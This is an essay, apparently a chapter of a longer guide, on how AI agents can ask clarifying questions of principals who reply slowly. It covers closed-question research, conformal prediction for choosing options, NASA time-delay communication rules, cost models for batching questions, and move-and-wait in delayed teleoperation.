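People who are learning a task ask mostly closed questions when answers are quick. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 12 people learn four simple tasks from videos, such as stacking colored circles as if making a sandwich. The learners could ask an experimenter anything and knew they weren't limited to yes-or-no questions, but 85% of their questions were closed and 81% were yes-or-no questions.

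Most of the questions (82%) were about a general feature of the task, such as whether the color of a circle mattered. Another 14% asked the experimenter to judge an action, and 4% asked to see one. Just 10% of the questions about features were open, asking what values were allowed ("What can it be?"), and the rest tested one possibility at a time.

This strategy works well when asking another question takes almost no time or effort. The learners asked about 41 questions each in sessions of about 25 minutes. A manager who reads messages twice a day would need almost three weeks to answer 41 questions if each depended on the one before. An agent working for that manager should ask for the whole rule ("Which details have to match before I merge two accounts?") and offer a few complete rules as options.

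In a second experiment, 18 people each taught a robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour soda. Simon asked two prepared questions of each of the three kinds. After pouring some cereal, it asked whether that was right. It asked people to demonstrate adding salt from a new starting position. It also asked about general features of pouring soda, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

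| Simon's question | Average time to answer | Rated easiest to answer | Rated smartest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this action right? | 3.3 seconds | 10 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Can you show me? | 24.1 seconds | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Does this feature matter? | 7.2 seconds | 5 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The average for feature questions includes a few people who had trouble understanding Simon. Without them, it was 4.1 seconds. Demonstrations took longest because people had to move the robot's arm, so the 24.1 seconds is weak evidence of how long it takes to write an answer to an open question.

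The quick answers sometimes left out important conditions. Fifteen of the 18 people answered the feature questions with a plain yes or no. One person who had answered "yes" later wrote in the questionnaire that this "would only work for a full box of cereal". Another could not answer yes or no because "it depended". Cakmak and Thomaz recommend closed questions but suggest that robots should also handle answers such as "sometimes".

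When a principal answers slowly, an agent that receives a bare "yes" may apply it for hours to cases the principal never had in mind. The agent can address this by including "it depends" among the options and asking what it depends on.

### Choosing the options by conformal prediction

Listing every answer an agent can think of makes a question slower to read and the likely options harder to find. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding which options to show and whether to ask at all. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

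Their example is a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labeled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the program records the probability it gives to each one. Comparing letters avoids a problem with comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.
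3. Beforehand, the researchers run these two steps on about 400 example situations for which they know the right option. For each one they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model was surprised by the right answer.
4. They choose a target success rate, such as 90%, and arrange the scores from lowest to highest. With 400 examples, the cutoff is the 361st score, because 90% of 401 is 360.9, which rounds up to 361.
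5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so the agent keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15. The records agent assigns a probability of 0.55 to merging accounts when both name and email address match, 0.25 to merging on email alone, 0.12 to merging none, and less to the rest. It keeps the first two and asks the manager to choose between them. If it assigned 0.9 to the first option, only that option would remain, and the agent would go ahead without asking.

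The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions among them, so the chance that it is no higher than the 361st score is at least 361/401, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model will keep more options and ask more often. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff, so that the guarantee has a 99% chance of holding for the particular 400 examples they collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by its worst step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

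KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the baseline methods. But it relies on a person who is available at each step and always chooses correctly. It aims to keep the list of options short on average, not to reduce the number of round trips, so a robot that asks at each of three steps must still wait for three replies, even if each list is short.

The 90% is also an average over all situations, so a wrong date format counts as much as a wrong deletion. An agent would need a much higher target for deletions, with enough examples to support it. Few agents have 400 past decisions by the same manager, and examples from another company might not resemble her decisions.

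An agent that has to wait hours for a second reply should always leave room for an answer it hasn't listed, since this adds only a line to the message. KnowNo treats "an option not listed here" like any other option and drops it when the model gives it a low probability, so the manager in the example above would see only two rules for merging.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions into precise logical formulas for robots. When the first model leaves several options, the system queries a second model and keeps only the options in both models' sets. It asks a person only if more than one remains. This is a sensible step before asking a slow principal, because querying another model takes far less time than a round trip. However, both models can make the same mistake. A person who is asked can halt the translation if none of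 the remaining options is right. *Conf-Gen* (2026) extends conformal methods to models that generate free text, and its tasks include deciding whether a request is clear enough to answer.

### Writing and testing the options

Conformal prediction filters options but does not write them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a customer-service agent first lists what the user's answer or situation might be, keeping only possibilities that would lead it to act differently. It then writes four closed questions that could distinguish between them. For the records agent, "the customer changed their name" and "the customer mistyped their name" would count as one possibility, because the agent would merge the accounts either way.

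Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also have the agent rehearse the exchange. The agent drafts several distinct questions and plays a user with each possible meaning in mind. The simulated user answers briefly, or replies "That is irrelevant" if the question does not fit what they meant. An agent with a slow principal has time for this, and any meaning that produces an "irrelevant" reply points to a missing option. The rehearsal cannot reveal a possibility the agent has not thought of, such as the branches with separate accounts.

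*Asking What Matters* (2026) examined which questions help software agents finish their tasks and which users can realistically answer. Answerable questions tended to cite evidence, ask for something specific, be narrow in scope and lead to an action. A small model trained on these findings, CLARITI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The experiment allowed only one round of questions. The paper lists this as a limitation, but it makes the experiment more relevant to principals who answer slowly. An AI judge scored the results and may not always agree with human users.

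These studies vary what agents ask about and how many questions they ask, but none compares open and closed questions to users about the same decision. The argument for choosing one form over the other is therefore still based mainly on surveys, robot experiments and the arithmetic above.

### What space crews learned about delayed messages

Even well-chosen options fail if the principal cannot tell what the message is about. Kathleen Mosier and Ute Fischer have studied this problem for NASA, whose crews near Mars would wait up to 40 minutes for a reply. SF State's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges* describes their early experiments, in which students played astronauts and engineers who had to repair a failing life-support system while each message took five minutes to arrive. The students lost track of which reply belonged to which message. Some forgot when they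 had sent a message, assumed after about six minutes that it was lost, and sent it again, which added to the confusion.

The researchers then wrote rules for delayed messages and tested them. *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay* (Mosier and Fischer, 2023) compared 24 three-person teams in a laboratory, some trained in the rules and some not. The trained teams were less likely to lose their shared understanding of the situation or to split related information across messages, but they misunderstood each other just as often as the untrained teams.

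In simulated space missions, trained crews rated their communication with mission control the same on days with and without a delay, while untrained crews rated it considerably lower on delayed days. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025), which reports this result, found 15 relevant spaceflight studies. Only four tested a remedy, so the evidence for any single rule is thin.

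*Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay* (Rader, Reagan and colleagues, 2015) collects lessons from NASA's practice missions on Earth. In one simulated medical emergency with a five-minute delay, the crew never received the flight surgeon's written advice. For most of the simulation, the surgeon believed they were following it, because their actions happened to match it. When they asked for advice, their wording was ambiguous, and he thought they wanted *further* advice.

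Several rules for agents follow from this work:

- **Begin with a header that names the subject and says whether a decision is needed.** Teams in simulated Mars fieldwork started doing this on their own to make important messages stand out, according to *Future Needs for Science-Driven Geospatial and Temporal Extravehicular Activity Planning and Execution*.
- **Put everything the principal needs into one message.** Controllers on NASA's practice missions found that one long but concise message saved time compared with going back and forth.
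- **Give each question a label, and use it in every later message about that question.** Rader and colleagues recommend naming both the subject and the time of the message being answered.
- **Record when the message went out and the earliest time a reply could arrive.** Until then, silence tells the agent nothing and it has no reason to send the question again.
- **Say what has already been answered.** "I have had no reply about merging" would have prevented the flight surgeon's mistake.
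- **Have someone else read the message first.** In the Mars fieldwork, as *Opportunities and Challenges of Promoting Scientific Dialog* describes, a designated team member proofread messages for clarity and grammar. An agent could give its draft to a second model that has not seen the task and ask what decision the message requests.

The principal also needs to know why the agent is asking. *Phrasing Questions* (2009) argues that a robot's wording should make clear the beliefs and intentions behind a question and help the listener give the kind of answer the robot needs. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) examines how people answer more accurately when a robot adds information to its question, such as the context and how uncertain it is.

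### A complete message

At 10:00, the records agent could ask the manager, "I've found some duplicates. Should I merge them?" She would read it at 17:00 without knowing what the agent counts as a duplicate, how many there are or what could go wrong. If she asked, she would not see the reply until 09:00 the next day. If she just said yes, the agent might merge the accounts of two different people.

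A complete version might read as follows:

> **Decision needed: which customer accounts to merge (question M1)**
>
> Sent Tuesday 10:00, for your 17:00 reading.
>
> While moving the customer records, I found 40 pairs of accounts that share an email address, and I expect to find more. The names match in 31 pairs and differ in nine, for example Maria Ortiz and Daniel Ortiz. My instructions don't cover duplicates, and I found no policy in the company files.
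>
> Which rule should I use for these pairs and any I find later?
>
> **A. Merge only if the name and email address both match (recommended).** This merges 31 pairs. Some customers may keep two accounts, which we can merge later.
>
> **B. Merge whenever the email address matches.** This merges all 40 pairs. If two people share an address, their invoices and loyalty points will be mixed, and separating them would be slow.
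>
> **C. Merge none.** This is the safest option for the data, but staff will still see two accounts for some customers.
>
> **D. Something else, or it depends.** A one-sentence rule is enough.
>
> I recommend A because a missed merge is easier to fix than a wrong one. I am fairly sure about the 31 pairs but don't know whether any customers have two accounts on purpose. If some do, how can I recognize them?
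>
> You can reply with just a letter. Until I hear from you, I will keep all accounts separate and carry on with the other records.

The agent asks for a rule so that the answer also covers the pairs it finds in the afternoon. It describes each option's consequences for invoices and staff, which the manager can judge without knowing how the new system works. The open question, about accounts that exist on purpose, addresses the assumption most likely to be wrong. The survey evidence suggests that option D alone might not prompt her to mention the branches.

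The message takes over a minute to read, far longer than the original question did. That adds to κ, but a follow-up would take the manager more time and delay the answer by 16 hours. A couple of lines would be enough for the date format.

When the reply arrives, the agent should write back what it understood and show how it applied the answer. NASA's controllers did this in writing, partly because written read-backs left a record. The agent's next report should include a few merged pairs so the manager can check that it applied the rule as she meant it.

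## Timing questions and sending them in batches

A clear question does little good if the answer arrives after the agent has finished the work it affects. But an agent that sends every question as it comes up will interrupt its principal many times a day, when one message could have covered several. A question can wait longer if its answer loses value slowly.

### How quickly answers lose value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this by giving agents missing information partway through their tasks. They used 84 tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection, with instructions from which a detail had been removed about the goal (such as the file format of the result), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or the context.

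Gulati and colleagues sent agents a missing detail partway through a task, without letting them ask for it. A message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" arrived when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, measured against the number of actions the same model took with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions and with the missing detail never supplied. They ran every combination three times with three or four models, for more than 6,000 runs in total. They counted a success if at least one of the three attempts worked, so the scores are higher than a single attempt would earn.

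The table shows the main results from two of their three task sets. MCP-Atlas consists of short jobs that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs.

| Tasks and missing detail | No answer | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
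| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal was almost as good as full instructions, but an answer 70% of the way through the task no longer helped. In one task, the agent had to export data for use in a spreadsheet. When the models had to guess the format, they chose JSON, which is meant for programs. A message at 10% corrected this. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

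Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful for longer, until about halfway through the task, and suggest that agents can often find the data themselves by exploring. The scores only weakly support this conclusion. Between 10% and 30% of the way through, the benefit of an answer fell from 38 points to 10 for goals and from 13 points to 3 for inputs, so both lost about three quarters of their value. The decline for inputs looks gentler mainly because the benefit was smaller to begin with.

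The samples are also small. The MCP-Atlas goal scores come from 18 task-model pairs, so one pair changes the score by almost 0.06. The drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is five pairs, and the scores at 30% and 50% differ by one pair.

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that, after the midpoint, an answer of any type leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Some of their results fit this claim, such as the scores for late inputs on MCP-Atlas. But on SWE-Bench Pro, even answers at 90% beat no answer by 12 to 25 points for goals, inputs and constraints. This may be because a programmer can still edit code near the end of a job, or because some of these repairs took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

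The remaining results show little or no effect of timing:

- **Office tasks.** On TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, agents with full instructions succeeded at most 29% of the time. Scores for goals stayed between 0.08 and 0.12 whether or not an answer came, and scores for constraints were zero throughout.
- **Constraints on MCP-Atlas.** Agents scored 0.12 both with full instructions and with no answer, so there was no benefit for a delay to reduce.
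- **Context.** The two sets of tasks that tested it had only five and 12 pairs.

The results for wasted work were more consistent. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because some of the extra actions taught the agent something useful.

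### Keeping an answer useful until it arrives

The percentages refer to when the answer arrives, which may be long after the agent asks if the principal is slow to reply. If the records agent sends a question just after the 09:00 reading, the answer comes at 17:00, when 40% of its 20-hour job is over. According to the MCP-Atlas figures, that is too late for most questions about the goal. The agent should ask those when the manager hands over the job and is still there to reply.

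When it can't, it can change the order of its work. Gulati and colleagues explain the loss of value by *commitment*, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing detail. If *C*(*t*) is the commitment at time *t*, then

**value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(*t*))**

The agents in the experiment had no reason to keep their commitment low, because they did not know that an answer was coming. An agent that has sent a question does have a reason, because it knows to expect an answer. If the records agent spends its first eight hours on records with no duplicates, it will still not have committed to any merging rule at 17:00, and the manager's answer will be as useful as it would have been at 09:00.

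### When agents ask on their own

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models could question a simulated user at any point. In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Claude 50%.

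That is late even with a user who replies at once. In the records project, the 43% point falls at 17:36, just after the manager has read her messages. She wouldn't answer a question sent then until 09:00, four hours after the job had ended.

Asking more often was not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions successfully and Claude 11%, but the two models differ in many other ways. The sessions covered only seven tasks, all from TheAgentCompany, and newer models may behave differently.

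### How often to send a batch

Suppose the principal can read a message at any time, and each interruption costs *K* however many questions the message contains. New questions come up λ times an hour, and each one costs *h* for every hour the agent holds it, through delay or work that may need redoing. *h* is $3 in the earlier example of an agent that carries on with a guess, and close to zero for an agent with plenty of independent work.

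If the agent sends a batch every *T* hours, interruptions cost *K*/*T* an hour. Each batch contains λ*T* questions that have waited *T*/2 hours on average, so holding them costs λ*hT*/2 an hour. The total is

**cost per hour = K/T + λhT/2**

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

**best interval = √(2K/(λh))**

With *K* = $15, λ = 1.5 and *h* = $5, the best interval is √4, or two hours.

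| Interval | Interruptions, per hour | Holding, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $30.00 | $1.88 | $31.88 |
| 1 hour | $15.00 | $3.75 | $18.75 |
| 2 hours | $7.50 | $7.50 | $15.00 |
| 4 hours | $3.75 | $15.00 | $18.75 |
| 8 hours | $1.88 | $30.00 | $31.88 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total being minimized by only 25%, so rough estimates of *K*, λ and *h* are good enough. The formula omits the principal's answering time because batching does not change that time.

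The formula treats all questions as equally urgent. If delaying a question costs $50 an hour, waiting even half an hour for the next batch costs more than a separate interruption. The agent should send that question immediately, along with any others it is holding, since the principal has to stop what she is doing anyway.

### Batching for contact windows

If a manager reads messages only at 09:00 and 17:00, an agent should time its batches to those hours. She won't see a question sent at 11:00 any sooner than one sent at 16:50, so the agent can hold it until shortly before 17:00 without adding delay. If the agent followed the two-hour rule instead, she would have several messages to read rather than one.

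The records agent should therefore collect its questions during the day and send them together before 17:00. Until then, it can drop the ones it has answered itself and improve the rest. It should leave some margin, because at $5 an hour, a question that just misses the 17:00 reading costs another $80 by 09:00.

The agent should also look for questions before they come up. At 1.5 questions an hour, 18 more would arise between 17:00 and the end of the job at 05:00, and the manager would see none of them in time. Before the window, the agent could scan the remaining records for cases its instructions don't cover, such as accounts with no email address. Teams that operate planetary rovers plan around fixed transmission times for similar reasons.

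For principals who check in at irregular times, Wang and colleagues suggest having questions ready when a session starts. The agent can prepare a batch and send it at the first sign that the principal is back. If a reply raises a new question, the agent should send it at once, since waiting two hours between batches makes no sense when the principal may be gone in ten minutes.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

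Batching is harder when the answer to one question determines the next. If the agent needs three yes-or-no answers in a row and each round trip takes 24 hours, asking one at a time takes 72 hours.

The agent can instead send a question tree, which includes the follow-up to every possible answer. The start of one might look like this:

1. Should I merge accounts when the name and email address both match? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
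2. Should the merged account keep the older customer number?
3. Should I link the two accounts so that staff can see both?

With three levels, a full tree has one question at the first level, two at the second and four at the third. The manager sees up to seven questions but answers only three, and the agent has everything it needs after 24 hours. The tree is smaller if some branches end early or lead to the same question.

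A full tree needs up to 31 questions for five levels and up to 1,023 for ten. The agent can keep the message short by writing follow-ups only to the answer it expects. Suppose it is 90% confident of a "yes" to each question. Its first message then contains three questions, and the chance that they settle everything is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it writes any later messages in the same way, the process takes 28.8 hours on average.

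| Method | Questions in the first message | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 1 | 72 hours |
| First question alone, then a tree for the other two | 1 | 48 hours |
| Likely branch only | 3 | 28.8 hours |
| Full tree | 7 | 24 hours |

The full tree saves less than five hours compared with the likely branch, and the manager has to sort through more than twice as many questions. The full tree is worth using when the agent has little idea how she will answer, or when each hour of delay does a lot of harm.

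A tree covers only the answers the agent foresaw. If the manager replies "it depends" to the first question, none of the follow-ups may fit. Asking for the whole rule, as in the message about merging accounts, is often better because her answer can settle several levels of the tree at once.

### What an interruption costs

The batching formula needs a value for *K*. Studies by psychologists and computer scientists suggest that the burden of an interruption depends on its timing and may not show up in how fast the person works.

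In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 16 people edit documents, summarize video clips and search the web. During some of these tasks, a news item filled the screen, and the participants had to choose a headline for it before going on. To decide when to interrupt, the researchers had first asked 25 other people to divide recordings of the tasks into steps. They expected the best moments to fall between clearly recognizable steps, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst to fall in the middle of a step.

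Interruptions at the worst moments caused 56% more annoyance and 49% more frustration than interruptions at the best moments. Participants also felt that a well-timed interruption showed more respect for their work. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took. Interruptions at the best moments were less annoying than those at random moments, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few participants.

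Adamczyk and Bailey propose software that normally holds a message until the person is free, but delivers an urgent one at the best moment within a time limit. The Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz developed a similar rule, *bounded deferral*, in which a system holds a message while someone is busy but delivers it after a set time even if they are still busy. An agent could base the limit on *h*. If waiting for a good moment would save the manager $10 of disruption and holding the question costs $5 an hour, the agent should wait no more than two hours.

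Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people to answer emails as a personnel manager. In some rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. Not counting the time spent on interruptions, people finished the emails in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when left alone. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote slightly less. They also rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions, and reported more frustration and effort.

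An agent that watched only the manager's output might therefore conclude that its questions do her no harm. It also can't assume that questions about her current project are harmless, because interruptions about personnel matters caused about as much stress in the experiment as unrelated ones. The evidence is mixed, however. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reports the opposite pattern, with longer task times but no effect on stress.

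The closest evidence on batching is a randomized trial by Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*. For two weeks, each of 237 smartphone users in India received notifications as usual, hourly, three times a day or never. They could still open any app to check for messages.

People who got three batches a day felt less stressed, more attentive and more productive than those with normal notifications, by a little over half a standard deviation on each measure. They also unlocked their phones less often, about 37 times compared with 57, but worried more about missing important notifications. Hourly batches had almost no effect beyond making people feel less interrupted. People who got no notifications were more anxious than those with normal notifications and no more attentive.

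Apart from the number of unlocks, these results are self-reported, and the analysis left out 108 people who had completed too few surveys. The benefits also may not last. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022) describes a study at a Dutch financial firm that asked some of its teams to check email only three times a day for a month. Those teams had fewer interruptions and were less exhausted at the end of the month, but the difference in exhaustion had disappeared two weeks later. The practice helped people most if they received a lot of email or did not think their colleagues expected instant replies.

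None of these experiments involved questions from AI agents, and a phone notification can usually wait without holding up anyone's work. The experiments give some support for sending a few messages at predictable times. They also suggest that an agent should agree on those times with the principal and provide a separate channel for emergencies, so she does not have to worry about missing something urgent.

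### Several agents sharing one person

Batching saves more when one person has several agents. Suppose four agents work for the manager, each with the costs in the two-hour example, and she can now read messages at any time. If each agent sends its own batch every two hours, the total cost to her company is $60 an hour. If a coordinating program combines their questions into shared batches, λ rises to 6, the best interval falls to one hour, and the cost falls to $30 an hour. Each agent gets its answers sooner, and the manager is interrupted half as often.

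The coordinator still has to decide which questions she should answer first if she doesn't have time for all of them. Wang and colleagues study this problem with a version of their single-agent model in which the person answers at most one question per period. The other agents can search for their answers while they wait.

Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each task always ranks the questions in the right order. In their example, each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search has a 75% chance of finding the answer for A and a 10% chance for B, while only the person can answer C. The person is always available, one search settles whether an answer is in the records, and none of the agents has other work. The table gives the expected total penalty for each choice of which question the person answers first.

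| Waiting tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **6.100** | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | **7.360** | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A. B's search will then probably fail, but another period of delay for B adds a loss of only 1. If she answers B instead, A's search fails just a quarter of the time, but the resulting delay adds a loss of 4. The expected loss is slightly lower if she answers A.

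Task C changes the order because it must wait until A and B are both resolved. If the person answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B still needs her answer and delays C by another period, for an expected loss of 0.45. If she answers B first, the chance that A still needs her answer is only 25%, and the expected loss is 0.125. This difference is large enough that B should go first.

Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in 2% of cases and changed which question the person should answer first in 0.8%. A simple ranking will therefore usually put the right question first. If no agent can find its own answer and none has other work, it is always best to order the questions by how much harm a delay would do, starting with the most harmful.

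#### Putting a price on attention

The larger problem is that agents ask too much when each considers only its own task. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a *pairwise price of shared attention*, which is the extra cost two tasks incur because they share a person instead of having one each. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the lowest expected costs of the tasks on their own and *V*₁₂ is the lowest cost when they share, the price is

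**V₁₂ − V₁ − V₂**

Suppose the person is available in half of all periods, and two agents can do nothing until she answers them. One loses 4 per period and the other loses 1. She should first answer the agent that loses 4. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which adds an average of 2 to its loss.

The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy adds up the costs of the separate tasks and of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the questions, searches and other work that give the lowest expected total. This avoids solving the whole problem exactly, which becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still need an answer. Its cost is at most twice the optimum when no search can succeed.

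Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and was at most 1.87% above it. The method reduced cost by 18% compared with always asking about the costliest task first, 31% compared with asking in random order, and 29% compared with searching once before asking.

Most of that advantage comes from weighing searches against questions sensibly. The prices add little when there are few tasks, and a similar policy without them cost only about 1% more on average. With 48 tasks, however, the prices reduced the cost by 12% because many more agents were competing for the same person. The policy also needs a reasonable estimate of how often the person is available. When it assumed a probability 0.2 too low, the cost rose to as much as 10% above the optimum.

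#### A test with language-model agents

In a final experiment, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol handled four purchases at a time. Each agent had to find the cheapest supplier that could meet a delivery deadline, but the instructions did not give the deadline. The agent could extract prices and calculate costs without it. To find the deadline, the agent could search documents that included outdated and unapproved figures, or ask a simulated person, who always answered correctly.

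The table shows average costs over ten sets of purchases in each row. "Separate" is the policy without prices for shared attention.

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise | Separate | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| One period in four | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
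| One period in four | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination mattered most when the person was rarely available and the penalty for searching was high. In that case, a search had a 24% chance of success, and finding the answer would save a single agent about 4.6 in waiting and interruption. The expected benefit of 1.1 was less than the search penalty of 1.5, so agents following the separate policy never searched. But a successful search also lets the person move on to the next agent, which saves that agent about four periods of waiting. Counting one other agent raises the expected benefit to about 2.1. Under the pairwise policy, agents searched 3.6 times per set of purchases and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0.

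The average saving over the separate policy in that setting was 11.2%, but it varied widely between sets because it depended heavily on when the person was available. The model predicts 9.4%. The agents made no mistakes and always recognized whether a search had succeeded. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they designed the documents, and the agents might do worse with a real company's files.

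The same reasoning applies when a manager has limited time at her 17:00 reading. If four agents have questions and she can answer only three, the coordinator should have the agents most likely to find their own answers look for them during the afternoon. It can then put the remaining questions in one message, starting with those where a delay would do the most harm, in case she stops early.

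## Working between contacts: delayed teleoperation and planetary rovers

Even a well-timed batch of questions leaves the agent on its own until the next contact. How much it gets done in that time depends on which decisions it can make without its principal. Engineers have studied this since the early 1960s, first with mechanical hands that people operated through an artificial delay, and later with rovers on Mars.

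### Move and wait

*Teleoperation* means operating a machine from a distance. Some engineers had assumed that a delay of a few seconds would make handling objects this way impossible. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) tested this assumption with a simple mechanical hand that could move in two directions and grip. People used it to grasp a small block, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They could see the hand and the block but not the controls they were moving.

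Delay made teleoperation slower but not impossible. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to. They made a move, waited to see the result, and then made a correction. This strategy became known as *move-and-wait*.

The pauses prevent people from reacting to an out-of-date picture. Suppose the hand travels at one inch per second and the picture is three seconds old. If the operator keeps the hand moving until it appears to reach the block, it is already three inches past. If they then correct without pausing, they overshoot in the other direction.

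Practice does not seem to remove the need to wait. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration* cites a finding by Held and colleagues that people essentially cannot adapt their movements to a delay of even 0.3 seconds. In a study of remote surgery, *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants moved and waited at delays of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

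In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) had participants guide a robot arm along a set path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. When participants could choose their own pace, they began to pause at delays beyond about 1.5 seconds, which took longer but kept the arm on the path. To stop them from waiting, the researchers then imposed a 90-second limit and used signals to pace each movement. Errors tended to grow with the delay, and some people could not finish, although the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant across all participants.

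### The cost of each wait

Move-and-wait makes the total time easy to predict. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives the equation in a form taken from a later review by Hokayem and Spong. With simpler symbols, it is

**T = R + Σ(M + P) + N(R + D) + G + D**

*T* is the total time, *D* the delay, *R* the operator's reaction time, *N* the number of moves and *G* the time it takes to grasp the object. *M* is how long a move lasts, and *P* is any pause after it beyond the delay. Σ means a sum over all the moves.

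Suppose the operator makes four moves of 1.5 seconds, each with a pause of half a second. Each reaction takes 0.2 seconds, and grasping takes one second. Without a delay, the job takes 0.2 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 0.2 + 1 = 10 seconds. The delay *D* is added once for each move and once at the end, so every second of delay adds five seconds to the job.

| Delay | Waiting | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 seconds |
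| 1.0 seconds | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2.1 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| 3.2 seconds | 16 seconds | 26 seconds |

With an eight-hour round trip, the same five waits would take 40 hours, and the ten seconds of work would hardly matter. An operator who can't shorten the delay can save time only by waiting less often.

Ferrell found that the number of moves rises with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to the permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error adds about the same number of moves. A principal who accepts a less precise result therefore saves round trips. If the manager of the customer-records project will accept any readable date format, the agent doesn't need to ask which one to use.

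### A test with a more capable arm

Sheridan and Ferrell's hand was much simpler than the arms engineers used in practice. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with an arm that had six *degrees of freedom*, meaning it could move and turn in every direction.

Black created the delay by running a single videotape through two recorders. One recorded the camera's picture and the other played it back 3.5 seconds later. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg. Each task had an easy and a difficult version, and half of the 360 trials used the delay.

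All three students moved and waited without being told to. Their first moves were too large, but they improved with practice. They made large moves to carry an object across the table and many small ones to line it up, so the delay lengthened the precise part of the job most. The average time again rose linearly with the number of waits, by slightly more than 3.5 seconds per wait. The jobs took about ten times as long as without a delay.

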